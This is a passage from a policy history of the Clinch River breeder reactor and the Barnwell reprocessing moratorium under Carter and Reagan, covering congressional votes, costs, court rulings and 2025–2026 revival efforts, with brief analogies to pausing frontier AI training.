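In 1976 the research organisation RAND published nearly the opposite advice for later breeders. *Alternative Institutional Arrangements for Developing and Commercializing Breeder Reactor Technology* (Johnson, Merrow and colleagues, 1976) described a fixed government contribution as the most promising way to a commercial breeder. The sum would be just enough to make an early plant cost about as much as the best alternative, so a utility would have risked its own money if costs rose. At Clinch River the utilities would lose their investment if the government cancelled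 the plant, but would pay nothing extra if it became more expensive. A company that pays for its own AI training has a stronger reason to stop when the results disappoint.

Companies with a stake in the reactor lobbied to keep it. Westinghouse had the contract to make the reactor, and Burns and Roe was the project's engineering firm. In mid-1977 a confidential report that Burns and Roe had written four years earlier became public. It called the Clinch River site "one of the worst ever selected" for a nuclear plant, because of cavities in the rock and doubts about the slopes. A Burns and Roe vice president told senators that the company had since dealt with most of the problems. The next year the firm's chairman met Carter, found that Carter had "no flexibility" on the breeder, and urged the House science committee to keep funding the original design.

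The industry's influence is easiest to see in the vote of 21 September 1977. LCV's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977) describes an amendment by Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican, that would have capped the government's share of any cost above $2.5 billion at half. The estimate was then $2.2 billion, so the companies would have paid more only if the cost rose again. They opposed the amendment bitterly, perhaps because they expected another increase.

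Coughlin's amendment lost by ten votes, but it got 34 more than the proposal to end the reactor had the day before, so a good number of members were willing to keep the project but not to give industry unlimited protection. Lobbying could easily have decided a vote this close.

There is less evidence that contracts decided the votes on ending the project. Sokolski, who worked against the reactor as a Senate aide in the early 1980s, writes that a majority of House members had received public works for their districts in exchange for their votes, and that others feared losing a favourite local project if they changed sides. He saw the later fight first-hand, but his summary of the earlier one is doubtful. He says the funding "always just squeaked through, mostly along party lines", but in September 1977 the House voted to keep the reactor by a margin of 84. Republicans held fewer than 150 House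 seats, so at least 97 of the 246 votes to keep it came from Democrats.

Contracts reached far beyond Tennessee. By December 1978, a plant in Indiana had nearly finished the reactor's 470-ton steel vessel, although nobody had yet cleared the trees from the reactor site. But a member with a contractor in the district might also have believed in the project, and some members ignored such interests. Coughlin, for example, came from the same state as Westinghouse, although he represented the Philadelphia suburbs and the company was based in Pittsburgh.

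### The case on the merits

Members of Congress had good reason to worry about energy. Arab producers had cut off oil supplies in 1973, and a national coal strike ran through the winter of 1977–78. Barry Goldwater Jr., a California Republican, cited the strike as a reason to rely more on nuclear power.

Official forecasts made the breeder look necessary. In 1974, according to Cochran and colleagues, the Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008. It believed that American uranium could fuel less than half of that in ordinary reactors, so breeders would have to provide the rest. Actual capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts. The forecast capacity would have produced four times as much electricity as the whole country used in 2008.

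The commission also published three studies of the breeder programme's costs and benefits. Like Schlesinger's review, they depended heavily on assumptions about uranium and electricity demand. They also depended on the discount rate, which sets how much a benefit decades away counts against money spent now, and on the cost of building a breeder. Until late 1975, planners assumed that within 15 years a breeder would cost no more to build than an ordinary reactor. In 1977 they decided that it would always cost between 25 and 75 percent more. Fuel savings would make up the difference only if the price of uranium rose to between $450 and $1,350 per kilogram.

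Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed the reactor, but economists with no history of opposing it agreed with him about the costs. *A Matter of Breeding*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, concluded that even pessimistic assumptions about uranium prices did not make the breeder cheaper.

Cohen's date of 1975 is therefore a little harsh on Congress. The revised construction costs arrived only in 1977, and Schlesinger's review that spring still included cases in which the country needed its existing breeder programme. A member who voted in September 1977 could honestly regard Clinch River as insurance against a uranium shortage. But the country was already spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on breeder research, which was also a form of insurance. Supporters answered that only a working power station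 could prove the design before the country built larger ones. Critics such as Teller replied that better technology would be available by the time anyone needed it.

Foreign competition also worried supporters. John Wydler of New York, the senior Republican on the House science committee, visited Moscow in March 1978 and then wrote to Carter. Soviet officials had told him that their 350-megawatt breeder on the Caspian Sea had been running for three years and that a 600-megawatt plant would open in 1980. Wydler warned that the Soviet Union might come to control the world market while the United States was "limping indecisively". He seems to have accepted what the officials told him. The Soviet programme later ran into more trouble than they had expected, and they scaled it back.

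Church made the most serious argument against Carter's policy. In a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1977), he argued that the plutonium age had arrived whether Americans liked it or not. He wanted the United States to strengthen international safeguards and work with other governments on rules for living with plutonium. A country that gave up the technology would presumably have less say in those rules. Mike McCormack, a Washington State Democrat, added that three dozen countries could already make nuclear weapons for $50 million, about 5 percent of the cost of the cheapest breeder. A government that wanted a bomb would therefore be unlikely to build a breeder to get one.

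McCormack's comparison left out thieves, and governments that had not yet decided whether they wanted a bomb. A *Washington Post* editorial in June 1977 replied instead that if Congress built the reactor, other countries would conclude that Carter's appeals for restraint were a trick to slow them down while the United States caught up.

Many Europeans already suspected this. In May 1980 Carter's national security staff noted that France, West Germany, Britain, Japan and others were as committed to breeders as ever. Supporters of the reactor could say they had been right about foreign governments, while Carter could blame Congress for spoiling the attempt. Neither side could prove its point, because the United States never actually stopped.

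### How Carter weakened his position

Carter started the fight without a settled plan for the site. On 7 April 1977 he announced that he would cut the reactor back to an experimental basis, although he had said elsewhere that he would end it. Answering questions that day, he suggested that a uranium enrichment plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio, might go to Clinch River instead. Jessica Tuchman of the National Security Council later told him this was technically impossible because the new plant could not operate apart from the existing one at Portsmouth.

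In February a group of Princeton scientists had written to suggest a more practical idea, using Clinch River for experiments with thorium. This would keep the project open with less risk of spreading weapons material. When Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, raised the idea on 16 April, Carter said that nobody had presented it to him before, and his staff could find no sign that he had seen the letter. The idea might have been a compromise that Tennessee's representatives could accept, but by then both sides had taken their positions.

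Carter's emphasis also shifted from weapons to money, though he used both arguments throughout his term. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) lists his reasons for ending the project as proliferation, falling need, and the plant's cost and obsolescence. But when the Senate energy committee sided with him in 1979, Carter welcomed the vote mainly as a way to save $1.5 billion. In his statement, he mentioned a "plutonium economy" once and did not refer to weapons.

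The argument about money was sound, but the cost of finishing the plant had not fallen as work continued. In late 1977 Carter had said that finishing it would cost taxpayers another $1.4 billion. After more than a year of further spending, inflation and rising estimates had left $1.5 billion still to pay. GAO nevertheless advised Congress in May 1979 to finish the reactor, partly because the project had already used $674 million. Congress could not recover that money by cancelling the project, so it had to decide whether a completed plant was worth the remaining $1.5 billion.

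Carter came closest to a settlement in March 1978, when his officials negotiated a plan with leading House members after he had signed the appropriation with $80 million for the reactor. The next year's money would go to a smaller demonstration breeder that used uranium fuel. Congress would add $160 million for a two-year study of a larger breeder that did not run on weapons-grade plutonium. Schlesinger promised that the study would employ 90 percent of the professionals on the Clinch River design team. Walter Flowers, an Alabama Democrat, welcomed the plan as a way out of the deadlock.

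Lloyd refused because she suspected that Carter would delay the study and never build anything. Her suspicion was reasonable, since he had spent a year trying to close the project. Tennessee's representatives might have accepted the study if they had cared only about existing jobs, but it offered nothing to the workers who would build a real plant, later estimated at more than 4,000.

The plan divided Carter's allies more than his opponents. Some House members who disliked nuclear power refused to fund any breeder, while others wanted to settle the matter. In April Lloyd proposed an amendment that rejected the plan and authorized $172.5 million for Clinch River. The reactor's supporters stayed together, and the amendment passed.

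In June the Senate energy committee revived the idea. Under its plan, Carter could abandon the reactor if he planned an alternative, but he would have to finish the design study by 31 March 1981. Some of his officials still wanted outright cancellation and hinted at another veto, but Carter accepted the plan in July. The House rejected it a few days later. In August Olin Teague, the chairman of the House science committee, told Carter that members felt "widespread uncertainty" about what he really wanted.

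The following spring Carter again tried to cancel the project outright. On 24 April 1979 Schlesinger sent the Senate a draft law to remove the project's authorization, the step that the Comptroller General had said two years earlier was necessary. Two days later the House science committee voted to begin construction. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania a month before had turned many Americans against nuclear power, but it played little part in the debate over the breeder.

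That summer Carter changed course again and proposed to delay construction while engineers modernised the design. The nuclear industry saw this as another delaying tactic. Environmental groups, which had supported him for two years, accused him of selling out. In July the House voted down his latest compromise and then rejected a proposal by Morris Udall of Arizona to close the project without building a replacement.

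Carter's mistakes may well have lost him the 1978 settlement, which had support in both chambers, but they don't explain his defeat in September 1977 well, when he needed 43 House members to change sides. Fear of an energy shortage probably did more than contracts to produce that majority. Support broke up in the early 1980s, as electricity use fell short of the forecasts and the reactor's estimated cost kept rising. If contracts had mattered most, support should have grown as the project placed more orders. Jobs and contracts did give the reactor its most determined defenders, who kept it going for several years after the energy case for it had collapsed.

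## What ended the project when a president supported it?

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 and soon backed the Clinch River project, which Carter had tried to stop. Workers began clearing the site in September 1982. But on 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against paying for the rest of the plant, which ended the project. Congress had kept the reactor going under Carter by funding it, and Reagan could not finish it without that money.

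### Reagan sides with Baker

Reagan had campaigned on cutting federal spending, and his budget director, David Stockman, wanted to cut projects like this one first. Stockman had led the fight against the reactor as a congressman, and he tried to leave it out of Reagan's first budget. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tennessee nuclear projects*, Reagan listened instead to Howard Baker of Tennessee, who had just become Senate majority leader. Camp (2017), in *Greater Abundance*, a history of American energy politics, interprets the decision as a favour to Baker, whose help Reagan needed to pass his tax cuts and loosen regulation.

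Reagan also defended the reactor on its merits. In an October 1983 letter quoted in the Congressional Record (1983), he wrote that ten years had passed since the Arab oil embargo and that finishing the plant would cost about as much as eight days of imported oil. This argument was weak because a breeder saves uranium, which the country had in abundance, and an ordinary reactor could replace oil just as well.

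The administration asked for $254 million for the reactor for fiscal 1982. In May 1981 the House science committee, which had strongly supported the reactor under Carter, voted 22–18 against the request, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor*. The full House restored most of the money in July, but by a much smaller margin than in 1977. The table gives the main floor votes from the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor (1981)*, its *1982 Scorecard Vote* (1982) and other LCV scorecards.

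| Date | Chamber | Question | Votes against the reactor–votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 1981 | House | Remove the year's $228 million | 186–206 |
| November 1981 | Senate | Cut the year's money by half | 46–48 |
| 14 December 1982 | House | Remove the money | 217–196 |
| 16 December 1982 | Senate | Restore the money | 48–49 |
| 26 October 1983 | Senate | Drop $1.5 billion to finish the plant | 56–40 |

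In the House, the share of votes against the reactor rose from 40 percent in September 1977 to 47 percent in July 1981 and 53 percent in December 1982. Members elected in November 1982 had not yet taken their seats, so almost the same people voted in 1981 and 1982. Twenty-one more members voted in 1982, which may explain part of the opponents' gain, but the reactor's supporters also lost ten votes. Camp suggests that after the election, departing Republicans no longer needed Reagan's goodwill and felt free to vote for a spending cut.

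Meanwhile, the administration was hurrying to start work at the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission twice refused to let work begin early, then agreed in August 1982 after a Reagan appointee changed his vote. An environmental group won a court order against the work, but an appeals judge in Atlanta overturned it on 22 September. Camp writes that the site manager rushed out around midnight and knocked down trees with a bulldozer.

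The project had little political margin left by then. *The Clinch River Folly* (England, 1982) reports that it survived a Senate vote that month by one vote, with three unsympathetic senators out of town. After the House and Senate disagreed in December, their negotiators allowed engineering and site preparation to continue but provided no money for construction. Congress also told the Energy Department to look for private funding.

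### Conservatives join the environmentalists

Environmental groups had opposed the reactor since the mid-1970s and kept losing. In the early 1980s they gained allies who liked nuclear power but disliked subsidies. Nader's *That Clinches It* lists the main partners as Public Citizen, the consumer group he had founded, the National Taxpayers Union, the Heritage Foundation and the Council for a Competitive Economy.

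Claudine Schneider, a Rhode Island Republican, led the campaign against the reactor in the House. In 1981 she obtained new cost and schedule figures from GAO. In June 1982, 36 Republicans and 55 Democrats asked Reagan to withdraw his next request for the reactor. In the Senate, Gordon Humphrey, a conservative Republican from New Hampshire, worked with the Democrats Dale Bumpers, Gary Hart and Paul Tsongas.

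Humphrey told the Senate that he had once supported the project because conservatives were expected to support nuclear power. He now argued that "you do not have to support everything radioactive to be conservative", according to the Congressional Record. Like Carter's allies in 1977, he stressed that other breeder research would continue without Clinch River. But he could also cite editorials from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Times*, which carried more weight with Republicans than Carter's arguments had.

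Henry Sokolski, who worked for Heritage and then for Humphrey, recalls how this alliance began. In 1981, he writes, Heritage's research director asked why he was testifying against a project that the foundation supported. Sokolski asked whether the director liked Howard Baker. "We hate Howard Baker," the director said, and then learned that the reactor was in Baker's state. Within two days, Heritage asked Sokolski to write a paper condemning the reactor.

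Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) supports part of this story, reporting a rumour that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for getting a tax increase through the Senate. Sokolski played down that motive when the magazine interviewed him, and said the reactor was exactly the kind of wasteful spending conservatives opposed. His later account gives the grudge much more importance. Both motives could have been real, since conservatives who disliked Baker would have been more open to the argument about waste.

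Sokolski probably overstates how much depended on the Heritage Foundation. Stockman had attacked the reactor in the 1970s, and conservatives had already helped defeat it in the House science committee in May 1981. Heritage's papers don't independently support Sokolski's account, because he wrote *Clinch River* (1982) and was the consultant for England's paper. Heritage more likely reassured conservatives who already had doubts than created those doubts.

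He also misdescribes the final vote. He writes that all "16 deciding votes" came from former supporters, but 16 was the margin of victory. The reactor's opponents had won 48 Senate votes the previous December, so they gained only eight more.

Humphrey's case on the Senate floor was almost entirely about money, and Camp also explains the defeat mainly by cost. Fear of an accident may have moved a few votes. Sokolski, relying on one unnamed aide, reports that several senators changed their minds after hearing about an Energy Department video in which concrete exploded on contact with molten sodium, the reactor's coolant. Camp adds that the reactor's critics were encouraged when Baker announced in 1983 that he would retire, perhaps because a departing leader has fewer favours to offer.

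The reactor also had a broad coalition behind it, including the AFL-CIO, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The day before the final vote, a trade newspaper reported that the Energy Department had offered to reserve $100 million of work for minority-owned firms to try to win votes from the Congressional Black Caucus. Mervyn Dymally, a California Democrat, was holding out for $150 million. By 1983, contracts no longer attracted enough supporters to save the project.

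### Who would pay for the rest?

The official cost estimate was $3.2 billion in 1981 and $3.6 billion in 1982. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) noted that the 1982 figure did not include the reactor's plutonium fuel. By September 1983 the estimate exceeded $4 billion.

Opponents preferred to quote GAO's figure of $8.8 billion. About $3.9 billion of that was interest on government borrowing, which the official estimates left out. Heritage therefore exaggerated the increase when it compared $8.8 billion with the early 1970s figure of $400 million.

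James McClure of Idaho, who chaired the Senate energy committee, erred in the other direction when he told the Senate that the reactor's cost had risen almost exactly in line with general prices. American consumer prices in 1983 were less than two and a half times their 1972 level, while the estimate for Clinch River had risen nearly sixfold, from $699 million.

Congress had asked for private money because the utilities' fixed contribution covered less and less of this total. The Breeder Reactor Corporation drew up a plan, and the administration sent it to Congress in August 1983. The plant needed another $2.5 billion. Under the plan, the government would provide $1.5 billion of that, and the utilities would pay the $175 million they already owed. New investors would buy a share of the plant for $150 million and lend the remaining $675 million.

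The new investors would take almost no risk. In 1990 the owners would repay the loans by issuing about $1.04 billion in bonds, which they would pay off over 30 years by selling the reactor's electricity. The Treasury would make up the difference if the sales brought in too little, and it would also pay for any cost overruns.

A House subcommittee asked Congress's budget analysts whether this would save money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) compared the plan with leaving the government to pay the remaining $2.3 billion itself, as existing agreements required. Until 1990, the private plan would save the government a net $666 million, because it would spend $825 million less on construction and lose only $159 million in taxes.

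After 1990 the comparison reversed, and private financing would leave the government about $2.6 billion worse off over the next 30 years. The government would give up $3.3 billion from electricity sales and $361 million in tax deductions, while collecting only $1.05 billion in new taxes. When the analysts discounted future sums by 6.75 percent a year, private financing would cost the government $248 million more than paying for everything itself.

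The private plan was expensive because the government was in effect borrowing from investors at a higher rate than it paid on its own debt. Bondholders would earn 7.5 percent after tax and the part-owners about 37 percent. The Congressional Budget Office tried six other sets of assumptions. In five of them, the private plan cost $17 million to $236 million more than public financing. In the sixth, it cost $59 million less, because the government was assumed to have to sell electricity to the Tennessee Valley Authority at cost for five years under public financing but not under private financing.

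Humphrey told the Senate that the office's director, Rudolph Penner, stood by these findings. McClure answered that the office had since admitted its comparison was invalid. He also objected that nobody was proposing to pay the full cost immediately, but the analysts had assumed ordinary spending through 1990. His stronger argument was that Congress had asked for a plan to reduce the federal budget, and this one did so for several years. But for a senator worried about the total cost to taxpayers, $248 million was a good reason to reject the plan.

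The plan would also have made the reactor much harder to cancel. Its supporters wanted the Senate to approve all $1.5 billion at once, with spending spread over seven years or more. The plan would have let the energy secretary sign contracts promising to repay the new investors with interest if the government ended the project "at any time". A later president or Congress that wanted to stop would have had to repay those investors.

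Supporters attached money for the reactor to a bill that included veterans' benefits. A similar tactic had worked against Carter, but this one failed in the Senate, where members could vote on the reactor separately. Humphrey moved to set aside the amendment that contained the money, and won 56–40 over the administration's opposition.

The House had already passed its version of the bill without money for Clinch River, and neither chamber had put any in the main energy appropriation for 1984. The vote did not formally terminate the project, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Confirmation of Notification Concerning Legislative Status* (1983). But the project's remaining money would last only a few weeks, and Baker accepted the result. By then the government had spent about $1.66 billion, obtained most of the reactor's components and dug a large hole in the rock beside the river.

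### Did Carter's delay help to end it?

McClure blamed Carter for putting the reactor on "virtual hold" for four years and said that without government interference it would already have been running. If he was right, Carter's deferral did not stop the project at first, but the delay may have helped to end it later.

The reactor was already late when Carter took office. The government had promised it for 1979, but the date had slipped to 1982 by 1974 and to 1984 by early 1977. McClure himself attributed the early delays to technical problems, safety and environmental concerns, and licensing.

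In June 1981 GAO reported a new date of February 1990 for the breeder reactor, six years later than the date Carter had inherited. Licensing had stopped in April 1977 and had still not fully resumed, which accounts for just over four years of the delay. The Energy Department expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to need another five months to reassemble its staff. Carter's deferral therefore explains about four and a half years of the delay, assuming licensing would otherwise have kept to its planned pace. It might not have, because the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made regulators more cautious about every reactor.

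Camp blames the contractors for neglecting the licence. They may have neglected it, but the administration had suspended the application, and the contractors could not revive it alone. The suspension was Carter's most effective measure against the project. Congress could make him spend money on the reactor, but it did not make his officials pursue the licence that construction required.

Delays continued after Carter left office. The Energy Department still officially planned to open the plant in 1990, but according to a Heritage memorandum that Humphrey read to the Senate, an internal study predicted another year and a half of delay and $300 million in extra costs. Sokolski says he drew a graph showing that from 1971 to 1983, Clinch River was always seven years and at least $2.1 billion from completion. The cost cannot be right for 1971, when the entire project was supposed to cost about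 $400 million. The seven years fit quite well, since the plant was eight years away in 1974, seven in 1977, nearly nine in 1981 and about seven in 1983.

Carter's delay mattered most because it kept the plant from being built. The department expected construction to take seven years, so it would have had to begin in 1977 for the plant to open in early 1984. Even if the opening date had kept slipping at its 1974 to 1977 rate, two years for every three that passed, construction would have begun by about 1981. The Senate would then have been voting in 1983 on a half-built plant with thousands of workers. Critics were desperate to win before the concrete was poured because, as Camp recounts, they feared that nobody could stop the project afterward.

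The delay also raised the cost. The Congressional Budget Office listed delays among the causes, along with licensing requirements, limits on funding and revised estimates, but did not say how much each had contributed. The estimate had already more than doubled by 1974, so Carter was not responsible for the steepest part of the increase. But the higher cost in the 1980s made it easier to recruit taxpayer groups and conservatives to oppose the project.

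The rival explanation is that the reactor would have failed anyway because the country no longer needed it. Electricity use fell by 1.9 percent in 1982, the first drop since the Second World War, according to the Heritage Foundation. McClure answered, correctly, that use had grown by 20 percent over the previous decade. But this did little for his case, because planners had expected the 7 percent annual growth of the 1960s to continue, which would have nearly doubled electricity use in ten years.

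Uranium had also become cheap. *Science* reported that a breeder would make economic sense only if uranium cost between $120 and $280 a pound. The Energy Department expected a price of $48 in 1995, and in mid-1983 uranium sold for about $20. According to a congressional study, breeders were quite unlikely to be competitive before 2020.

Breeders were in trouble even in countries that had not deferred them. By late 1982 the group financing West Germany's breeder at Kalkar had broken up, and the French programme was short of money. Starting construction made a reactor harder to cancel but did not guarantee its completion. France still finished its large breeder, which was already under construction, but in the United States a public power agency in Washington State abandoned two unfinished reactors and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

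Falling demand and cheap uranium explain why Congress eventually turned against Clinch River, but they do not fully explain why it could still end the project in 1983. The economist Linda Cohen told Michaud that the case for a commercial breeder had collapsed by 1975, yet Congress kept paying for another eight years. If the reactor had been under construction during those years, its supporters could have argued much more convincingly for finishing it.

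Carter's opposition may also have delayed the project's end. While he was president, Republicans who voted against the reactor were siding with him against the nuclear industry, but after he left they could cast the same vote as a protest against wasteful spending. This may explain some of the shift in the House by July 1981, although the 1980 election had also changed its membership.

Carter's delay probably helped end Clinch River, because it left the plant unbuilt while the economic case against it grew stronger. The delay would have achieved much less if uranium had become scarce. Reagan would then have inherited a better design, a warehouse full of components and a Congress with good reason to build the reactor.

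## What happened to the parts of the deferral that did not depend on Congress's money?

Carter had more lasting success with reprocessing than with the Clinch River reactor, and he needed no vote in Congress to get it. The reprocessing deferral mainly affected a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, that private companies were building with their own money. They needed a federal licence to run it, and eight months after Carter's announcement the licensing agency stopped considering their application. Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company has reprocessed commercial fuel in the United States since.

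### A nearly finished plant without a licence

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a permit to build a reprocessing plant and then a licence to operate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to refuse the licence if it believed that operating the plant would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. A company could therefore spend heavily on building a plant and then be refused a licence to operate it.

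Allied-General Nuclear Services, the joint venture behind Barnwell, took this risk with much official encouragement. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, a later U.S. Claims Court case over the plant, the government did not dispute that its officials had pressed private companies to enter the business. Allied-General said officials had also suggested partners for the venture and arranged for it to get land from a neighbouring nuclear weapons site.

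Construction began in February 1971. That summer a court set aside many of the government's environmental rules for nuclear projects, so the plant needed a new review. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* (1988), regulators let the owners "proceed with construction at their own risk" in the meantime.

In 1974 regulators decided that they could not approve large-scale reprocessing until they had studied the environmental effects of recycling plutonium throughout the industry. They later proposed to issue some licences while the study continued, but in May 1976 a federal appeals court refused to allow this, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC* (1976). So when Carter took office, the Barnwell plant could not open commercially until regulators finished the study, and stopping the study would keep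 the plant from opening.

### A request to an independent agency

Carter could not order the commission to stop, because Congress had made it independent of the president. But soon after his April 1977 announcement, the commission postponed its hearings and its chairman asked for the president's views. Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, replied in October. In a letter quoted by the Department of Justice, the White House told the commission that ending the proceedings would help the president's efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons.

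The commission invited public comment on Carter's position. On 23 December 1977 it ended the study and most of the licensing cases that depended on it. It promised to reconsider after two studies of alternative fuel cycles, one international and one American, which it expected to take about two years.

Allied-General sued, and so did Westinghouse, which had applied to build a similar plant at Anderson, South Carolina. Twenty electric utilities supported them. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their challenges in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979).

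The companies pointed out that the commission had to license any applicant who met its requirements, unless it found a danger to security or health. It had made no such finding. The judges agreed that the commission needed such a finding to refuse a licence, but held that it could postpone a decision without one. Congress had given the commission unusually broad powers, and in 1968 the Supreme Court had let the agency that regulated natural gas prices suspend new price filings for two and a half years.

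The companies also argued that the commission had surrendered its independence. They noted that Congress had given the president a say over nuclear exports, but not over licences for plants at home. The commission had openly given Carter's request "substantial deference" because he spoke for the country in foreign affairs. It had also reasoned that finishing the proceedings would waste effort if the new studies then forced it to start again.

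The judges answered that an independent agency may listen to the president. They found no evidence that Carter had interfered improperly or that the commission had given in to him. The commission had examined his argument, consulted others and agreed. The difference between giving in and agreeing is a fine one here, since the White House got exactly the result it had asked for. But the commission could have refused, so this part of Carter's moratorium depended on persuasion.

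The Third Circuit also said that the commission could not dispose of the applications "simply by declaring an open-ended moratorium". The court considered a pause of about two years reasonable, but the companies could return to court if it went on too long or became a disguised refusal.

The two studies were complete by early 1980, but the pause continued. The commission asked the White House whether Carter had changed his mind. Eizenstat replied in July that reopening the proceedings would be "inimical to national security", wording that closely followed the legal test for refusing a licence. The commission again asked for comments. Allied-General, which was trying to sell the plant to the government, asked only for more time. It never went back to court to force a decision, so the judges never had to decide how long a moratorium could last.

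### Who had to bear the loss?

In March 1983 Allied-General sued the government for $500 million. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and courts sometimes treat a severe regulation as a taking. Allied-General argued that officials had drawn it into the business and then sacrificed Barnwell as a "bargaining chip" in talks with other countries, without finding anything unsafe about the plant. The government accepted the "bargaining chip" description for the sake of argument but denied owing any money.

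The U.S. Claims Court dismissed the case as premature because the commission had not yet refused a licence. The judge added that Allied-General would have lost anyway, because it had built the plant under a law that already made the licence depend on national security. She compared the company to food manufacturers that had invested in artificial sweeteners and then lost money when researchers linked some sweeteners to cancer. The owners had to bear the loss when Barnwell failed because they would have kept any profits.

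The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, also ruled against the owners in February 1988, which ended the case. The Department of Justice had asked the Supreme Court to let the decision stand. According to the summary in its filing, the judges relied first on the rule that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. The government owed nothing because it had acted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

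The judges held, as a separate ground, that the owners built Barnwell knowing the commission would have to consider national security, even if they had not foreseen this particular worry. Officials had encouraged them but never promised a licence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

A company that had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell lost as well. The Federal Circuit held in *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States* (1988) that a business that loses a customer because of the government's action cannot claim a taking on that ground. The company could still pursue a separate claim for breach of contract.

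The owners' knowledge of the licensing law is the more convincing ground. Nobody had found that Barnwell was dangerous, and Carter was mainly concerned about what other countries would do if it opened. But the owners could hardly deny that they had needed a licence from the start. A government that paused frontier training could not use this argument under present law, because AI companies need no licence to train their models.

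### Reagan lifts the deferral

On 8 October 1981 Reagan announced that he was lifting the "indefinite ban" on commercial reprocessing. He promised to remove regulatory obstacles and said that private companies should take the lead (Reagan Library, 1981). The commission did not restart its proceedings, and Allied-General did not ask it to.

Reagan had considered offering more. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan expected to lift nuclear-recycling curb* (1981), a leaked draft promised to make reprocessing profitable by having the government buy the plutonium for its breeder programme. In the final statement, Reagan ordered only a study of whether the government could buy plutonium from private firms for no more than it spent making its own.

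The breeder programme would have needed little plutonium from Barnwell anyway. Sokolski recounts that in 1983 the Energy Department expected Clinch River to need 6.2 tons of plutonium to start up and run for five years, and planned to take most or all of it from the nuclear weapons stockpile. Barnwell was designed to reprocess 1,500 tons of spent fuel a year, and about 1 percent of spent fuel is plutonium. In one year at full capacity, it could have produced about twice as much plutonium as Clinch River was expected to need for startup and five years of operation. Congress ended the reactor project in October 1983.

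Ordinary reactors can also run on plutonium mixed with uranium, but the country was not ready to supply that fuel. The government told the Claims Court that companies would have to build and license factories to make the fuel, and build casks to carry spent fuel to Barnwell. Each power station would need a licence amendment before it could use the new fuel. Barnwell also had to solidify its liquid waste within five years of producing it and send it to a federal repository within ten. The government had no repository and did not expect one before the late 1990s. Because uranium was so cheap, utilities had little reason to pay for these steps.

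### Was it the cost or the fear of another reversal?

Investors also had good reason to distrust the government. The commission had stopped licensing at one president's request, and Reagan had changed the policy with a statement that his successor could withdraw just as easily. After the courts rejected Allied-General's claim, investors knew that the government might close a new plant without compensating them.

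Reprocessing was in trouble before Carter. The only commercial plant that ever operated in the United States, at West Valley, New York, had closed by 1972. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Recycling Reconsidered* (2026) lists poor economics among the reasons.

Allied-General's behaviour after 1981 also suggests that cost mattered more. It had already paid for most of Barnwell, and an Energy Department report in March 1983 described the plant as capable of commercial operation. If the owners had expected its income to exceed the remaining costs, they would have had a strong reason to apply for a licence. The Claims Court judge even suggested suspending the lawsuit while they did so, but they asked her to dismiss the case instead so that they could appeal.

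Fear of a reversal could still have affected that choice, because the waste plant and fuel factories needed new investment that another president might make worthless. In 1983 the engineering company Bechtel proposed to run Barnwell as a demonstration in partnership with the government, which would have split the cost and political risk between them. The Reagan administration refused and also agreed to end federal research at Barnwell. The government had spent about $100 million on that research since 1977, although Carter had said the plant would get no federal funding.

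Carter's moratorium probably did stop Barnwell from opening around 1980, when its owners still wanted to run it. Cheap uranium then did more than politics to keep it closed. If uranium had become scarce, companies would have had good reason to apply again after Reagan's announcement, and the commission would have had to consider their applications.

### The attempt to revive reprocessing in 2025 and 2026

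Donald Trump has gone further than Reagan. His Executive Order 14302 of May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) makes it federal policy to use nuclear fuel more efficiently "through recycling, reprocessing, and reinvigorating the commercial sector". The government also has a growing waste problem to solve, with about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel at 73 sites around the country and some 2,000 tons added each year, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy*.

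On 22 April 2026 the Department of Energy invited companies to propose reprocessing plants, with the first applications due by 19 June. It also offered to lease land at a federal nuclear site in Idaho to a company that would finance, build, run and eventually dismantle a plant there.

The commission has also become more open to reprocessing. One of its members, David Wright, told a House panel in April that the commission could license reprocessing under existing rules, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The commission has since proposed rules that would speed up licensing, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* reports.

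Oklo, an American reactor developer, plans to build a fuel recycling plant at Oak Ridge, near where the Clinch River reactor would have stood, according to Power Magazine. In August 2026 the French company Newcleo gave the commission its plan for licensing an American factory that would make fuel from plutonium and uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Newcleo sets out plan for licensing of US MOX plant* (2026).

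Both projects are at an early stage. Trump's approach has the same weakness as Reagan's. The government is offering land and quicker approval but expects private investors to pay, so recycled fuel will have to compete with fresh uranium. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Used nuclear fuel recycling* (2026) argues that the country needs the technology but acknowledges that earlier American programmes were costly.

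Investors also face the old political risk that a later president could revoke Trump's orders. A law would give them more security. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed a bill to encourage reprocessing, S. 3016, among those before Congress in August 2026.

### Did other countries follow?

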